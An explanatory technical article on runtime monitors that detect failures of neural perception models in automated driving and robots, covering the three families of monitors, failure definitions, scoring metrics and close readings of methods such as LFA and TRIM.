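# Detecting failures of perception models at runtime: past failures, inconsistent outputs and uncertainty estimates

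## What is runtime failure detection, and what are its three families?

Runtime failure detection means noticing, while a robot or vehicle is operating, that its perception model has produced a wrong output. A perception model is software that turns sensor data, such as camera images, into a description of the surroundings, for example where a car is or which pixels show road. Today it is nearly always a deep neural network. Roboticists also call the task introspection, self-assessment or runtime monitoring. Most of the research is on automated driving, with a smaller share on mobile robots, drones and aircraft.

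Suppose a car's object detector receives an image of a street with four parked cars and one pedestrian, and returns four boxes labelled "car", all at high confidence. It would return the same boxes if the pedestrian were not there, so nothing in the output would cause the path-planning software to brake. *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020) calls such an unannounced error a silent failure. *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman) describes a 2018 case in which an automated Uber vehicle failed to correctly detect and track a pedestrian with a bicycle, and the pedestrian died.

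### Why test accuracy is no help during a drive

Developers measure a detector's accuracy on a test set, a collection of images in which people have marked the correct boxes by hand. These boxes are called the ground truth. There is no ground truth on the road, so the car cannot measure how well the detector is doing on the current frame. The test result is an average, so it cannot be used to predict which objects the detector will miss. For example, if a detector finds 95% of the pedestrians in a test set, developers still cannot tell from that figure which pedestrians it will miss on the road.

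The average measured in testing may not hold in deployment. As Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) point out in *Run-time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, developers usually split one large dataset into a training part and a test part, so the test images resemble the training images far more closely than images from the street will. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub measured how performance changes when the test images come from a different dataset. They trained Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on one of two driving datasets (KITTI and BDD) and tested it on both. They scored it by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1. Average precision summarises, for one class of object, how well the detector avoids false detections as it finds more of the real objects, and mAP is the mean over the classes. With the larger of two networks, the detector trained on BDD scored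 0.499 on BDD and 0.259 on KITTI, while the one trained on KITTI scored 0.377 on KITTI and 0.182 on BDD.

Those detectors date from 2020 and had modest training sets, so the halving is not a reliable forecast for current models. Better models reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best detector at the time on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, had a mAP of around 63% on test images from the same source as its training images.

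The usual remedy is to run a second component, the monitor, beside the perception model, which is called the base model. The monitor computes an alarm score for each input and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a preset threshold. The alarm triggers a fallback. In the scheme of Yatbaz and colleagues, the car hands over control if it relies on a human driver as backup, and otherwise carries out a minimum-risk manoeuvre.

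A runtime monitor has no ground truth, so it can only look for signs that tend to accompany errors. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists four places to look for them: a second source such as another sensor, domain knowledge such as Newton's laws, the consistency of outputs over time, and the internal workings of the network. Engineers could apply the first three to any perception software, but the last is specific to neural networks.

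### What counts as a failure

Cheng and colleagues list four ways an object detector can go wrong: it can miss an object, report one that isn't there, assign the wrong class or get the size wrong. A monitor has to give a yes-or-no answer to whether the detector has failed, and research groups use different criteria for failure.

Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, call a frame a failure if the detector misses even one object in it. They pair each detection with the real object of the same class that it overlaps most, and accept the pair only if the intersection over union (IoU) is at least 0.5. IoU is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Any unpaired real object counts as missed. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub instead compute mean average precision (mAP) separately for each frame and call the worst k per cent of frames failures, with k depending on the application.

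These two rules can label the same image differently. Suppose a frame contains ten pedestrians and ten cars, and the detector finds all the cars and nine of the pedestrians, with no false detections. Average precision is 1.0 for cars and about 0.9 for pedestrians, so the frame's mAP is about 0.95, which passes almost any threshold. Under the missed-object rule, the frame is a failure. Keser and Knoll avoid mAP labels because a high average can hide a missed object in this way. But their own rule ignores false detections, so a frame in which the detector finds every real object and adds five that don't exist counts as free of error, although the car may brake hard for one of them. Rahman and colleagues preferred mAP because it reflects false detections and badly placed boxes as well as missed objects. Because their threshold is a percentile, k per cent of the images used to set it count as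 failures however good the detector is.

Other perception tasks need other rules for what counts as a failure. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, and a failure can be a segment (a connected patch of one class) whose IoU with the true region is too low. A network that predicts a steering angle, a distance or a position is always off by some amount, so someone has to set a limit on the error before any output can count as a failure, as Ferreira and colleagues note.

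Even a fixed rule contains choices that affect how many errors are counted. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) cites a scheme that requires an IoU of 0.7 for a car but only 0.5 for a pedestrian. Under this scheme, a box with an IoU of 0.6 is a correct detection for a pedestrian, but for a car it counts as both a missed object and a false detection. If a detector follows a cyclist through a long sequence but loses her for a single frame, a test may count that frame as a missed object or deliberately ignore it if the gap is irrelevant to the driving task, according to the *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023). *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) goes further and scores monitors only on hazardous errors, with credit for ignoring benign ones.

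The definition of failure matters because the same labels are usually used to train and evaluate the monitor. If those labels cover only missed objects, the monitor isn't trained to catch detections of objects that aren't there, and its score doesn't measure whether it can. For the same reason, scores of 0.9 under two different definitions are not comparable, even on the same images.

### The three families

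In their 2021 survey, Rahman, Corke and Dayoub sorted monitors by how they arrive at an alarm, and found three trends.

Monitors of the first family learn from past failures. Developers run the base model on labelled images, record where it succeeded and where it failed, and train a second network to tell the two groups apart. At runtime, this network estimates whether the base model will fail on each new frame. The idea is older than deep learning. An early example in the survey is an evaluator that Jammalamadaka and colleagues built for software that estimates human poses. The survey also includes methods that use past performance at a location. Gurău and colleagues used a robot's earlier visits to a location to predict how well its pedestrian detector would work there, and granted or denied the robot autonomy accordingly. These methods all rely on new failures resembling past ones.

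A second family of methods looks for inconsistent outputs. Ramanagopal and colleagues used two cameras with overlapping views. If the detector finds a car in the left image, the distance between the cameras determines roughly where that car must appear in the right image, and the lack of a detection there suggests a missed object. This check doesn't require collecting failures in advance, but it works only when at least one of the two outputs is right. If the detector misses the car in both images, the outputs agree and the check doesn't catch the error.

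Uncertainty estimates make up the third family. The base model, or a part that developers add to it, produces a number for how unsure the model is. One popular method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network several times on the same image with a different random set of neurons switched off each time. The more the box around a pedestrian moves or disappears across runs, the less sure the model is of it. Rahman and colleagues also include tests for inputs unlike anything in the training data in this family. Uncertainty estimates can miss errors when the model is wrong without being unsure, which the survey described as happening often with networks on robots in open surroundings.

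### Where the monitor looks, and whether it has seen failures

The survey draws two further distinctions, both of which cut across the families.

Monitors differ in where in the pipeline they get their evidence. A monitor can use the input, the base model's activations (the numbers that the internal layers compute on the way to an answer), or the output, which consists of boxes, classes and confidence values. Daftry and colleagues used the input, predicting from the camera image and the apparent motion in it whether a small drone was about to fail at navigating. An input monitor is independent of the base model, which simplifies the engineering, but Ferreira and colleagues warn that it is hard to anticipate which inputs the model will fail on without inspecting the model. An output monitor uses exactly what the rest of the car receives, but this is less detailed than what the inner layers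 hold. Activations contain more detail, but the designer has to choose which layer to use and how to process it. Ferreira and colleagues found no agreed guidance on this choice, since different layers and methods work best on different datasets.

It is also unsettled whether access to a model's activations improves predictions when a strong monitor already has the relevant observable information, a question that *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes as underexplored. The answer matters to anyone who buys a perception model as a sealed product, because they can't access its activations.

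The other distinction is between explicit and implicit monitors. An explicit monitor learns before deployment from examples of the base model's successes and failures. An implicit monitor needs no such examples, and raises an alarm when two outputs disagree or an image looks unfamiliar. This saves the labour of collecting failures, but the monitor's score measures disagreement or unfamiliarity, and someone still has to show that these correlate with errors.

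"Explicit" is almost another name for the first family. By a count of the survey's summary table, 15 of the 35 entries are explicit. Of those, 12 come from the past-failures family, two from the uncertainty family and one from the inconsistency family.

### Where the borders blur

One exception in that count is the work of Schubert and colleagues, who trained a small model on an object detector's outputs to separate true detections from false ones and estimate their IoU. Another is the work of Rottmann and colleagues, who did much the same for the segments predicted by a segmentation network. Rahman and colleagues mark both as explicit monitors of the output, but place the first under past failures and the second under uncertainty and confidence.

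Learned confidence scores raise the same difficulty. Corbière and colleagues trained an extra network, ConfidNet, to estimate the probability that a classifier gives to the correct class. Developers can compute this probability only where they know the correct class, and it is low where the classifier erred. ConfidNet therefore learns from errors, but the survey classifies it as an uncertainty method and marks it as implicit.

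Activation-pattern monitors are the hardest to assign to one family. They record which neurons in a layer were on or off for the training images, and raise an alarm when a new image's pattern is too far from all the recorded ones. Rahman and colleagues count this as an inconsistency check because they consider the prediction inconsistent with the training data, although the monitor does not compare two outputs. Cheng, who helped invent the method, and colleagues present it as a way to detect unfamiliar inputs, which would put it in the third family. Yatbaz and colleagues put it under past experience.

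Later reviews classify monitors differently. In 2023, Yatbaz and colleagues sorted them first by the task of the base model (classification, object detection, segmentation or other), arguing that a method for one task may not suit the architecture of another. Within each task they distinguish four approaches. They keep uncertainty and inconsistency from the 2021 scheme but split the past-failures family into monitors that estimate a performance figure, such as accuracy or mAP, and monitors that store encoded memories and look them up at runtime. They use "past experience" only for the second group, a narrower meaning than in the 2021 review.

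Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues came from safety engineering and asked how a monitor fits into the system. They mainly distinguish internal mechanisms, where the base model learns to report how far to trust it, from external ones, which someone else can build later. They divide the external ones by what they watch: input, activations, output or other sensors. The main division is useful to engineers because any change to an internal mechanism means retraining the whole model. However, the scheme puts methods from the same 2021 family into different categories. For example, checking a detector against its own earlier frames counts as output monitoring, while checking it against a second camera falls under other sensors.

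*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with that survey, proposes dividing monitors by the threat they address. The first type monitors operating conditions, checking whether the aircraft is flying in the situations its engineers designed for. The second detects unfamiliar inputs, and the third detects inputs that the model gets wrong, however familiar they are. The 2021 scheme has no category for monitors of operating conditions.

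There is no single correct classification. The three families of 2021 have the advantage of grouping monitors by the kind of evidence behind an alarm, and therefore by how they can miss a failure. The boundaries between the families are not strict, so it is still necessary to check what data a monitor compares or learns from.

### How to score a monitor

For each input, a monitor either raises an alarm or doesn't, and the base model is either right or wrong, so the results fit in a table with four cells. Here is an invented test with 1,000 frames, in which the base model is wrong on 50.

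| | Base model wrong | Base model right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Monitor recall is the share of failures that set off an alarm, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of failure-free frames that set one off, here 95 of 950, or 10%. The acceptance rate (called "coverage" in selective classification) is the share of all frames on which the system keeps using the base model's output. If every alarm leads to rejection, that is 865 of 1,000, or 86.5%. The accepted frames still include 10 failures, a failure rate of about 1.2%, compared with 5% without a monitor.

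Accuracy, the share of frames that the monitor sorts correctly, is 895 of 1,000, or 89.5%. A monitor that never raises an alarm would be right about all 950 failure-free frames and score 95%. It scores higher despite detecting no failures, because failures are rare and accuracy gives every frame equal weight. Ferreira and colleagues therefore warn against using accuracy on unbalanced data.

When failures are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can also produce more false alarms than true ones. In the table, 95 of the 135 alarms are false. At ten frames a second, the rate in an example by Cheng and colleagues, a perception system processes 1,000 frames in 100 seconds, so this monitor would produce 95 false alarms in under two minutes of driving, though many would probably come in bursts. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* reports that some of the monitors it compared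 raised so many false alarms that the driving functions would not use the base model's output.

Lowering the alarm threshold raises both recall and the false-alarm rate. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids the choice of threshold by summarising performance across all of them. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is useful for comparing methods and is most often the headline figure in the field's papers. But a car runs at one threshold, and the monitor with the best AUROC can miss more failures there than a rival. When Keser and Knoll tested monitors for DETR, a transformer-based detector, on KITTI, their own method had the best AUROC, 0.912 against 0.891 for a simpler monitor that reads only the last layer. At the thresholds in use, however,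 their method missed 21% of the failure frames, while the simpler monitor missed 6%.

One remedy is to report monitor recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, commonly 5%, but this figure still leaves out delay. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian for 50 frames in a row, and the monitor raises an alarm on all but the first five. Its recall on that stretch is 90%. At ten frames a second, however, the first alarm comes half a second late. A car at 50 km/h covers about seven metres in that time, and it may have needed that distance to brake.

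## How does a monitor learn from past failures?

A monitor of the first family is a small classifier trained on examples of the base model's failures and successes. Most of the work goes into collecting these examples, since the base model's mistakes aren't already labeled.

### The training procedure

Developers first freeze the base model, meaning they stop changing its weights, because the monitor learns the mistakes of that particular model. If they retrain the base model later, it will make different mistakes, and the monitor may need retraining too.

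They then run the frozen model on labelled images it was not trained on, compare each output with the ground truth, and mark each image as a failure or a success by the rule they have chosen. Keser and Knoll, for example, split the 7,481 labelled images of KITTI into three parts. They trained their detectors on 60% of the images, used the detectors' mistakes on another 20%, about 1,500 images, as training examples for the monitor, and tested the monitor on the last 20%.

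For each frame, the developers also save features, a list of numbers that the monitor will use to make its prediction. In most recent work, these come from the base model's activations. A layer has hundreds of channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers that shows how strongly the layer responds to one pattern at each position in the image. The grids are too large for a small classifier to handle well, so developers pool them, replacing each grid with one number, such as its mean or maximum. A layer with 256 channels then gives 256 numbers. Pooling discards position, so a monitor that relies on it can report that a frame probably contains a failure, but not where the failure is.

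The classifier turns the features into a score between 0 and 1. Failures are usually rare, so its training has to account for the imbalance. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) used 22,507 training frames, of which 3,040 were failures. Labelling every frame a success would be right for 86.5% of them, and ordinary training pushes the classifier towards doing that. Keser and Knoll correct for this by multiplying the penalty for errors on failure frames by the ratio of successes to failures, which would be 6.4 on TRIM's data. Other developers sample failures and successes equally often during training, or use focal loss, a training penalty that gives little weight to frames the classifier already labels correctly with high confidence.

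After these corrections, the score no longer estimates the probability of a failure. With a weight of 6.4, a well-fitted classifier gives a score of 0.5 to a frame whose real chance of being a failure is about 13.5%, so there is no particular reason to use 0.5 as the alarm threshold. Developers should choose the threshold on a separate set of labelled frames, for instance by taking the highest one that still catches 95% of the failures there. The monitor's own training frames are unsuitable because a classifier separates the frames it has learned from better than it separates new ones. Not every paper documents this step; Keser and Knoll, for example, mention a selected threshold but don't explain how they selected it.

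### Why the failures come from held-out images

A detector makes few mistakes on its training images, so collecting failures from them would save developers labeling work but give the monitor few examples to learn from. Suppose a detector fails on 2% of its training frames and 15% of new ones. A set of 1,500 training frames would yield 30 failures, compared with 225 from the same number of new frames.

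The failures would also differ from those on new images. After long training, the detector's remaining errors on the images it was trained on tend to involve unusual cases, such as a badly drawn label or a pedestrian who is almost entirely hidden. On new images, it also misses ordinary pedestrians who look unlike the ones it has seen. A monitor that had learned only from the unusual cases would be unlikely to raise an alarm when the detector misses an ordinary pedestrian.

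Images held back for the monitor can't be used to train the detector. Keser and Knoll don't measure how much their detectors would have improved with those labeled images, so it is hard to tell whether the monitor was the best use of them.

### From human poses to a flying drone

*Has My Algorithm Succeeded?* (Jammalamadaka, Zisserman and colleagues, 2012) already applied most of the procedure to software that locates a person's head, torso and arms in a photograph. The researchers ran four published pose estimators on thousands of annotated people, mostly in film and television frames. They counted a pose as a success if its distance from the annotated pose was below a fixed limit. Only 9% to 18% of the poses passed.

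The evaluator was a linear support vector machine, which separates two groups with a flat boundary. Of its 59 features, 49 came from the estimator's output and mostly described how widely its probability for each limb was spread over the image. The other ten described the area around the person, including its brightness, how much of it lay outside the picture and how much neighbouring people overlapped. For the least accurate of the four estimators, AUROC rose from 0.56 with the estimator's own score to 0.90 with the evaluator. For the most accurate, it rose only from 0.78 to 0.82. Across the four, the gain shrank as accuracy increased. Four estimators are too few to establish a rule, but a monitor that helps a weak model may not help a strong one as much.

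Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems*, built a monitor called ALERT that used only generic image features. It learned from 14 kinds of feature, such as colour, texture and edges, to predict how well a given system would do on an image. Since ALERT didn't need the base model's output, a robot could skip a bad frame without running the base model on it. ALERT predicted failures better than chance on several tasks, including segmenting images, finding the vanishing points of a room and predicting how memorable a photograph is. Where the base model had its own confidence score, that score often did better than ALERT, but combining the two worked better than either, so the image features held some information about failures that wasn't in the score.

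Zhang and colleagues also gave several answers to the objection that if a classifier can predict when the base model will be wrong, the same knowledge should be used to correct the base model. Some vision systems don't learn at all, so they can't be retrained. Knowing that a segmentation is bad reveals almost nothing about which of the many alternatives is correct. Ordinary training also rewards a model for correct labels, not for lowering its confidence when it is about to fail. Finally, the monitor could use information that the base model lacked. This last answer is weaker for today's monitors, which mostly use the base model's own activations. The others apply fairly well to object detectors, since an alarm that something in a street scene was missed doesn't show where its bounding box should be.

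ALERT's usefulness depended on the penalty for a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues gave the base model one point for a correct answer, took away half a point for a wrong one and gave nothing when it declined to answer. When the base model declined in response to ALERT's warnings, it scored up to seven times as many points as before. ALERT helped only at intermediate penalties, because a model does best by always answering when the penalty is tiny and by never answering when it is very large. In one of six applications, ALERT helped when the penalty was between 0.41 and 0.67 points, while in another the range was 0.14 to 9.

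Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to drone navigation in *Introspective Perception*. According to a survey by Rahman and colleagues, the monitor extracted features with a convolutional network and classified them with a support vector machine. Daftry and colleagues concluded that raw sensor data predicts failures better than a classifier's uncertainty does. In ALERT's results, however, the base model's own score was often the better predictor. Later work on object detectors mostly used the activations instead of the image.

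### Missed signs and falling precision

*Did You Miss the Sign?* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2019) builds on the observation that when a traffic-sign detector misses a sign, its network usually still contains a patch of strong activations at the sign's position, though they are too weak to produce a detection. The monitor finds such patches wherever the detector has reported nothing. It takes the strongest activation in each of 4,640 channels for each patch, and a classifier uses these values to decide whether the patch is a missed sign or something else.

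At 80% recall, precision (the share of alarms that are right) was about 90%, both on Belgian images and on German ones from a dataset that neither network had trained on. In simulated fog, it fell to between 76% and 80%. A classifier that looked only at the image patches the detector had rejected reached 49% precision on the clear Belgian images. The recall figure somewhat overstates performance because it counts patches and so omits any sign that leaves no trace in the activations. Rahman and colleagues also considered lowering the detector's confidence threshold, but to keep the miss rate in fog and rain at its clear-weather level of 25%, they would have had to accept every box the detector proposed.

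The monitor worked even though it was trained on the same Belgian images as the detector, contrary to the usual advice. The detector must have made enough mistakes on those images for the monitor to learn from. The paper doesn't test whether held-out images would have worked better.

In 2020, the same group, Rahman and colleagues, built a monitor that predicts whether a detector's mean average precision (mAP) on a whole frame will fall below a limit. Its inputs are the mean, maximum and standard deviation of every channel in the last layer of Faster R-CNN's backbone, the part of the detector that extracts features from the image. With the smaller of two networks, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.902 on KITTI and 0.820 on BDD. Using the channel means alone gave 0.876 on KITTI.

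One of their baselines used the number of confidently detected boxes as a failure score, because they expected crowded frames to be harder. On KITTI its AUROC was 0.128 with the smaller network and 0.110 with the larger one, so reversing the score gives 0.872 and 0.890. With the larger network, an alarm for frames with few boxes would therefore have beaten every trained monitor in the comparison, the best of which reached 0.855. A likely reason is that the failure rule depends on average precision. If a frame contains a single pedestrian and the detector misses her, average precision for pedestrians drops to zero, whereas one miss among ten barely lowers it. On BDD the reversed count reaches only about 0.64, well below the trained monitor, but the KITTI result shows that a high AUROC can come from something as simple as how crowded the scene is.

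Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub's *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020) used a sliding window of ten frames instead of a single frame, because a detector's mAP can jump between two nearly identical images and a monitor that follows each jump raises needless alarms. The monitor combined activations from all the convolutional layers of the backbone, sorted each window into one of five mAP bands, and raised an alarm for anything below 0.4. The detector, the monitor and the test each used a different dataset. Across two detectors and four arrangements of the datasets, AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.93. The monitor took 3.3 milliseconds per run, compared with 28 for the detector, and used about a fifth as much memory.

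These results contain two apparent errors. One baseline, which reads only the detector's boxes, has the same four scores for both detectors but with two of them swapped, which looks like a copying error. In one arrangement, the reported false-alarm rate of 6.4% at 95% recall implies an AUROC of at least 0.889, but the reported AUROC is 0.873. The monitor's lead over the baselines is wide enough that it may well be real, but the exact figures are best treated with caution.

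### Layer Feature Attention

Most later monitors of this kind read a single layer, usually the last. Early layers hold fine detail and late ones hold the general content of the scene, and it isn't obvious in advance which will show a failure. Keser and Knoll's method, Layer Feature Attention (LFA), reads four layers and learns how much weight to give each.

Both detectors, Faster R-CNN and DETR, use a ResNet-50 backbone, whose four stages output 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels. LFA averages each channel over the image and converts the four resulting lists to a common length. It then adds a fifth list of the same length, the classification token, which starts out the same for every image and collects information from the other four. An attention block computes a query *q* from the token and a key *k* from each list, and gives list *i* a weight proportional to exp(*q*·*kᵢ*/√*d*), where *d*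 is the length of the query. The weights add up to 1. The lists contribute to the token in proportion to their weights, and a small network turns the result into a failure score. The parts after the frozen detector have 1.8 million parameters in total, while the single-layer monitors used for comparison have 11.2 million.

The labels follow the missed-object rule, so a frame counts as a failure if even one car or person is unmatched. The table shows the AUROC of LFA and two other methods trained the same way, and the share of failure frames each one misses at the chosen threshold.

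| Dataset and detector | LFA | Last layer only | Confidence scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.912, misses 21.0% | 0.891, misses 6.0% | 0.854, misses 18.1% |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.842, misses 19.9% | 0.793, misses 19.9% | 0.735, misses 31.3% |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.805, misses 13.2% | 0.774, misses 33.3% | 0.798, misses 41.9% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.716, misses 3.1% | 0.697, misses 4.2% | 0.701, misses 16.5% |

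LFA has the highest AUROC in all four rows, but on BDD100K it beats a monitor that uses only the detector's confidence scores by less than two points.

The first row is the case mentioned earlier, in which the monitor with the best AUROC misses the most failures. Keser and Knoll attribute this to DETR's accuracy on KITTI, which leaves few failure frames and unbalanced labels. Their other figures don't fit this explanation well. The last-layer monitor has a recall of 94% and an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.95, so 96% of its alarms are right and it raises fewer than 4 false alarms per 100 failures. But with that recall and an AUROC of only 0.891, it must raise an alarm on at least 5% of the failure-free frames. Both can be true only if failures make up about 60% or more of the test frames. Unless the paper calculates F1 in some unusual way, failures were common in that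 test, and the reason for LFA's high miss rate is still unclear.

The lowest miss rate in the table, 3.1%, needs a similar check. Keser and Knoll report no false-alarm rates, but an AUROC of 0.716 combined with that miss rate implies false alarms on at least a quarter of the failure-free frames.

Keser and Knoll tested what the attention block contributes by replacing it with a plain average of the four layers, and then with concatenation. On KITTI with Faster R-CNN, both versions reached an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.793 for the last-layer monitor and 0.842 for full LFA. Reading several layers therefore accounts for more than half of the gain. Full LFA missed 20% of the failures and the simpler versions about 27%, a difference they attribute to attention. But the F1 scores are almost equal, so LFA must have caught the extra failures by raising more false alarms.

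The weights differ between datasets. The second layer gets half the weight on KITTI, the third gets two thirds on BDD100K, and the first gets almost none on either. A layer picked by hand on one dataset may therefore be the wrong one for another.

### TRIM

LFA evaluates each frame separately, but many failures build up over time, for example when a cyclist gradually disappears behind a van. TRIM, by Yatbaz and colleagues, uses a short sequence of frames instead. It monitors CenterPoint, which detects objects in point clouds from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses.

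Its data come from nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each, with two labelled frames per second. A frame is a failure if the detector has no box of the right class within three metres of at least one road user. Only road users up to 50 metres ahead of the car and 5.5 metres to either side count. This excludes, for example, a missed car on the far side of a junction, which would matter less to the driving.

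TRIM summarises each channel by five statistics: its mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. The percentiles show how weak and how strong the activations get without depending on a single extreme value. The best version uses two blocks of the backbone, with 128 and 256 channels, for a total of 1,920 numbers per frame. A small convolutional network processes these numbers for the current frame and the three before it, which together span 1.5 seconds. The network takes 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, not counting the time to extract the statistics.

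On the 150 test scenes, AUROC was 0.686 with one frame and 0.704 with four, and longer sequences hardly helped. The evidence for the small gain from extra frames is limited. Repeated training runs varied by only about 0.003, but that variation reflects randomness in training, not the choice of scenes. The four-frame monitor scored 0.736 on the validation scenes, and Yatbaz and colleagues attribute the 0.032 gap to differences between the scenes. This gap is larger than the gain from the extra frames, although both versions were tested on the same scenes. The 0.704 is also probably a little optimistic, because it comes from the best of seven combinations of layers compared on those test scenes.

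It is also unclear whether TRIM learned from failures on scenes its detector hadn't trained on. TRIM's 560 training and 140 validation scenes add up to the size of the official nuScenes training set, on which developers normally train CenterPoint, and the paper doesn't state which scenes its detector trained on. The detector failed on 14% of the frames in those 700 scenes and on 15% in the test scenes, so it can't have performed much better on scenes it had trained on, though its activations could still differ between those and new scenes.

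Yatbaz and colleagues also trained versions to predict failures in advance. With a larger set of layers, AUROC was 0.692 for the current frame, 0.687 for 1.5 seconds ahead and 0.668 for 2.5 seconds ahead. A monitor that only recognised present failures, and so gave no early warning, would still get part of the later scores, because when the detector misses a car now, it often still misses it two seconds later. Yatbaz and colleagues acknowledge this and leave predicting when a failure begins to future work.

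As a baseline, they used the detector's own confidence, raising the alarm score when the highest confidence in the frame was low. Its AUROC was 0.436, worse than chance. They attribute this to failure frames tending to contain more objects. On a street with twenty road users, the detector is more likely to miss one, but it is also more likely to have at least one other in plain view and report it with near certainty. The highest confidence therefore tends to be high in the frames where something is missing. This is a weak confidence baseline because it uses only the most confident box in each frame. Keser and Knoll's classifier, which learned from confidence scores, did far better than chance on camera images. If failure frames really are more crowded, a plain count of the detected objects might also predict TRIM's failures, but the paper doesn't test this.

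### What TRIM's scores mean in alarms

The 150 test scenes contain 6,019 frames. The detector fails on 918 of them and succeeds on 5,101, so the false-alarm rates that Yatbaz and colleagues report for the four-frame monitor can be converted directly into numbers of false alarms.

| Monitor recall | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.239 | 459 | about 1,220 | 27% |
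| 80% | 0.502 | 734 | about 2,560 | 22% |
| 90% | 0.642 | 826 | about 3,270 | 20% |
| 95% | 0.759 | 872 | about 3,870 | 18% |

At 95% recall, fewer than one alarm in five is right. Random alarms would be right 15% of the time, the share of failures in the data. The single-frame version has a false-alarm rate of 0.818 at this recall, so using four frames avoids about 300 false alarms out of nearly 4,200. At 50% recall, slightly more than one alarm in four is right, but the monitor misses 459 failures. Even these figures are optimistic, because the thresholds appear to come from the test scenes. With a threshold from other data, recall could be lower than planned.

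All these figures are per frame, not per event. If a parked van hides a pedestrian for five seconds and the detector misses her throughout, that makes ten failure frames but only one dangerous situation, and a single early alarm might be enough. False alarms probably come in runs too. The table therefore can't show how often a driver would hear a new warning, or how many missed road users would pass without one. It does show that at 95% recall the alarm would be on for 79% of the frames. Yatbaz and colleagues accordingly propose TRIM as one signal to combine with others, not as a standalone alarm.

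## Where do failure examples come from, and do they carry over to new conditions?

The better a base model gets, the harder it is to train a monitor for it, because there are fewer failures to learn from. The training data that Yatbaz and colleagues used for TRIM came from about three hours of driving, and the detector failed on 3,040 frames, or 13.5% of them. If it had failed on only 1%, the same three hours would have yielded about 225 failure frames. Collecting 3,040 would then take about 42 hours of driving, and annotators would have to mark the road users in about 304,000 frames, including the 99% on which the detector did not fail.

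Annotators also miss objects. Keser and Knoll show two KITTI frames in which the detector found objects that nobody had labelled, distant vehicles in one and a bicycle in the other. Their monitor raised an alarm on both frames. They suggest that such alarms can reveal gaps in perception, but this is doubtful because the detector did find the objects. An object that both the annotator and the detector miss does more harm, because the frame then counts as a success and the monitor learns not to raise an alarm on the kind of scene where it should.

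Counting milder errors as failures provides more examples. Rabiee and Biswas (2023) argue in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* that a monitor doesn't need many examples of catastrophic failure, because small errors are much more common and often have the same causes. For instance, a robot's moving shadow regularly causes small errors in the robot's position tracking, and these errors become dangerous only when the shadow fills most of the picture.

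There is little evidence on milder errors for object detectors. Yatbaz and colleagues varied the maximum allowed distance between a detection and the real object from one to four metres. As the limit got stricter, TRIM's AUROC rose, but its false-alarm rate at 95% recall hardly changed. A stricter limit adds failure examples, but it also changes which test frames count as failures, so the higher AUROC doesn't prove that the extra examples improved the monitor.

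### What an update does to the examples

When retraining changes the base model's mistakes, the human labels are still valid, so developers can find the new mistakes by running the retrained model on the same held-out images and comparing its outputs with those labels. This takes computing time but no new annotation.

Images on which a detector fails are also among the most useful for improving it. But once developers add them to the detector's training set, they are no longer held-out images, and the monitor needs new ones.

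If the perception model is retrained from scratch, a monitor that reads its activations may also fail because a given channel may respond to a different pattern, so the monitor's old weights no longer fit. Rabiee and Biswas accept that their monitor needs retraining after an update, but they assume, without testing it, that small updates leave the pattern of errors mostly unchanged, so a short round of further training would be enough.

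Retraining the monitor also means choosing its alarm threshold again. Yatbaz and colleagues trained TRIM's best version three times on the same data, changing only the random seed. AUROC barely changed, but at a fixed threshold of 0.5, recall averaged 66% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the false-alarm rate averaged 37% with a standard deviation of 9 points. A threshold that suited the old monitor may therefore be quite wrong for the new one, even when the base model hasn't changed.

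### Learning from a place or a route

Robots that return to the same places can build up a record of failures there. Gurău and colleagues' system for granting or denying a robot autonomy, mentioned earlier, used such a record. According to Rabiee and Biswas, the system predicted the pedestrian detector's performance from both the current sensor data and the location.

This works best for failures with a fixed cause, such as a statue that the detector repeatedly mistakes for a pedestrian. It works less well for rare failures, because a robot needs many visits to learn that a place is safe. If the detector has made no mistake in *n* independent visits, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate there is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. The limit is 45% after five such visits and about 3% after 100.

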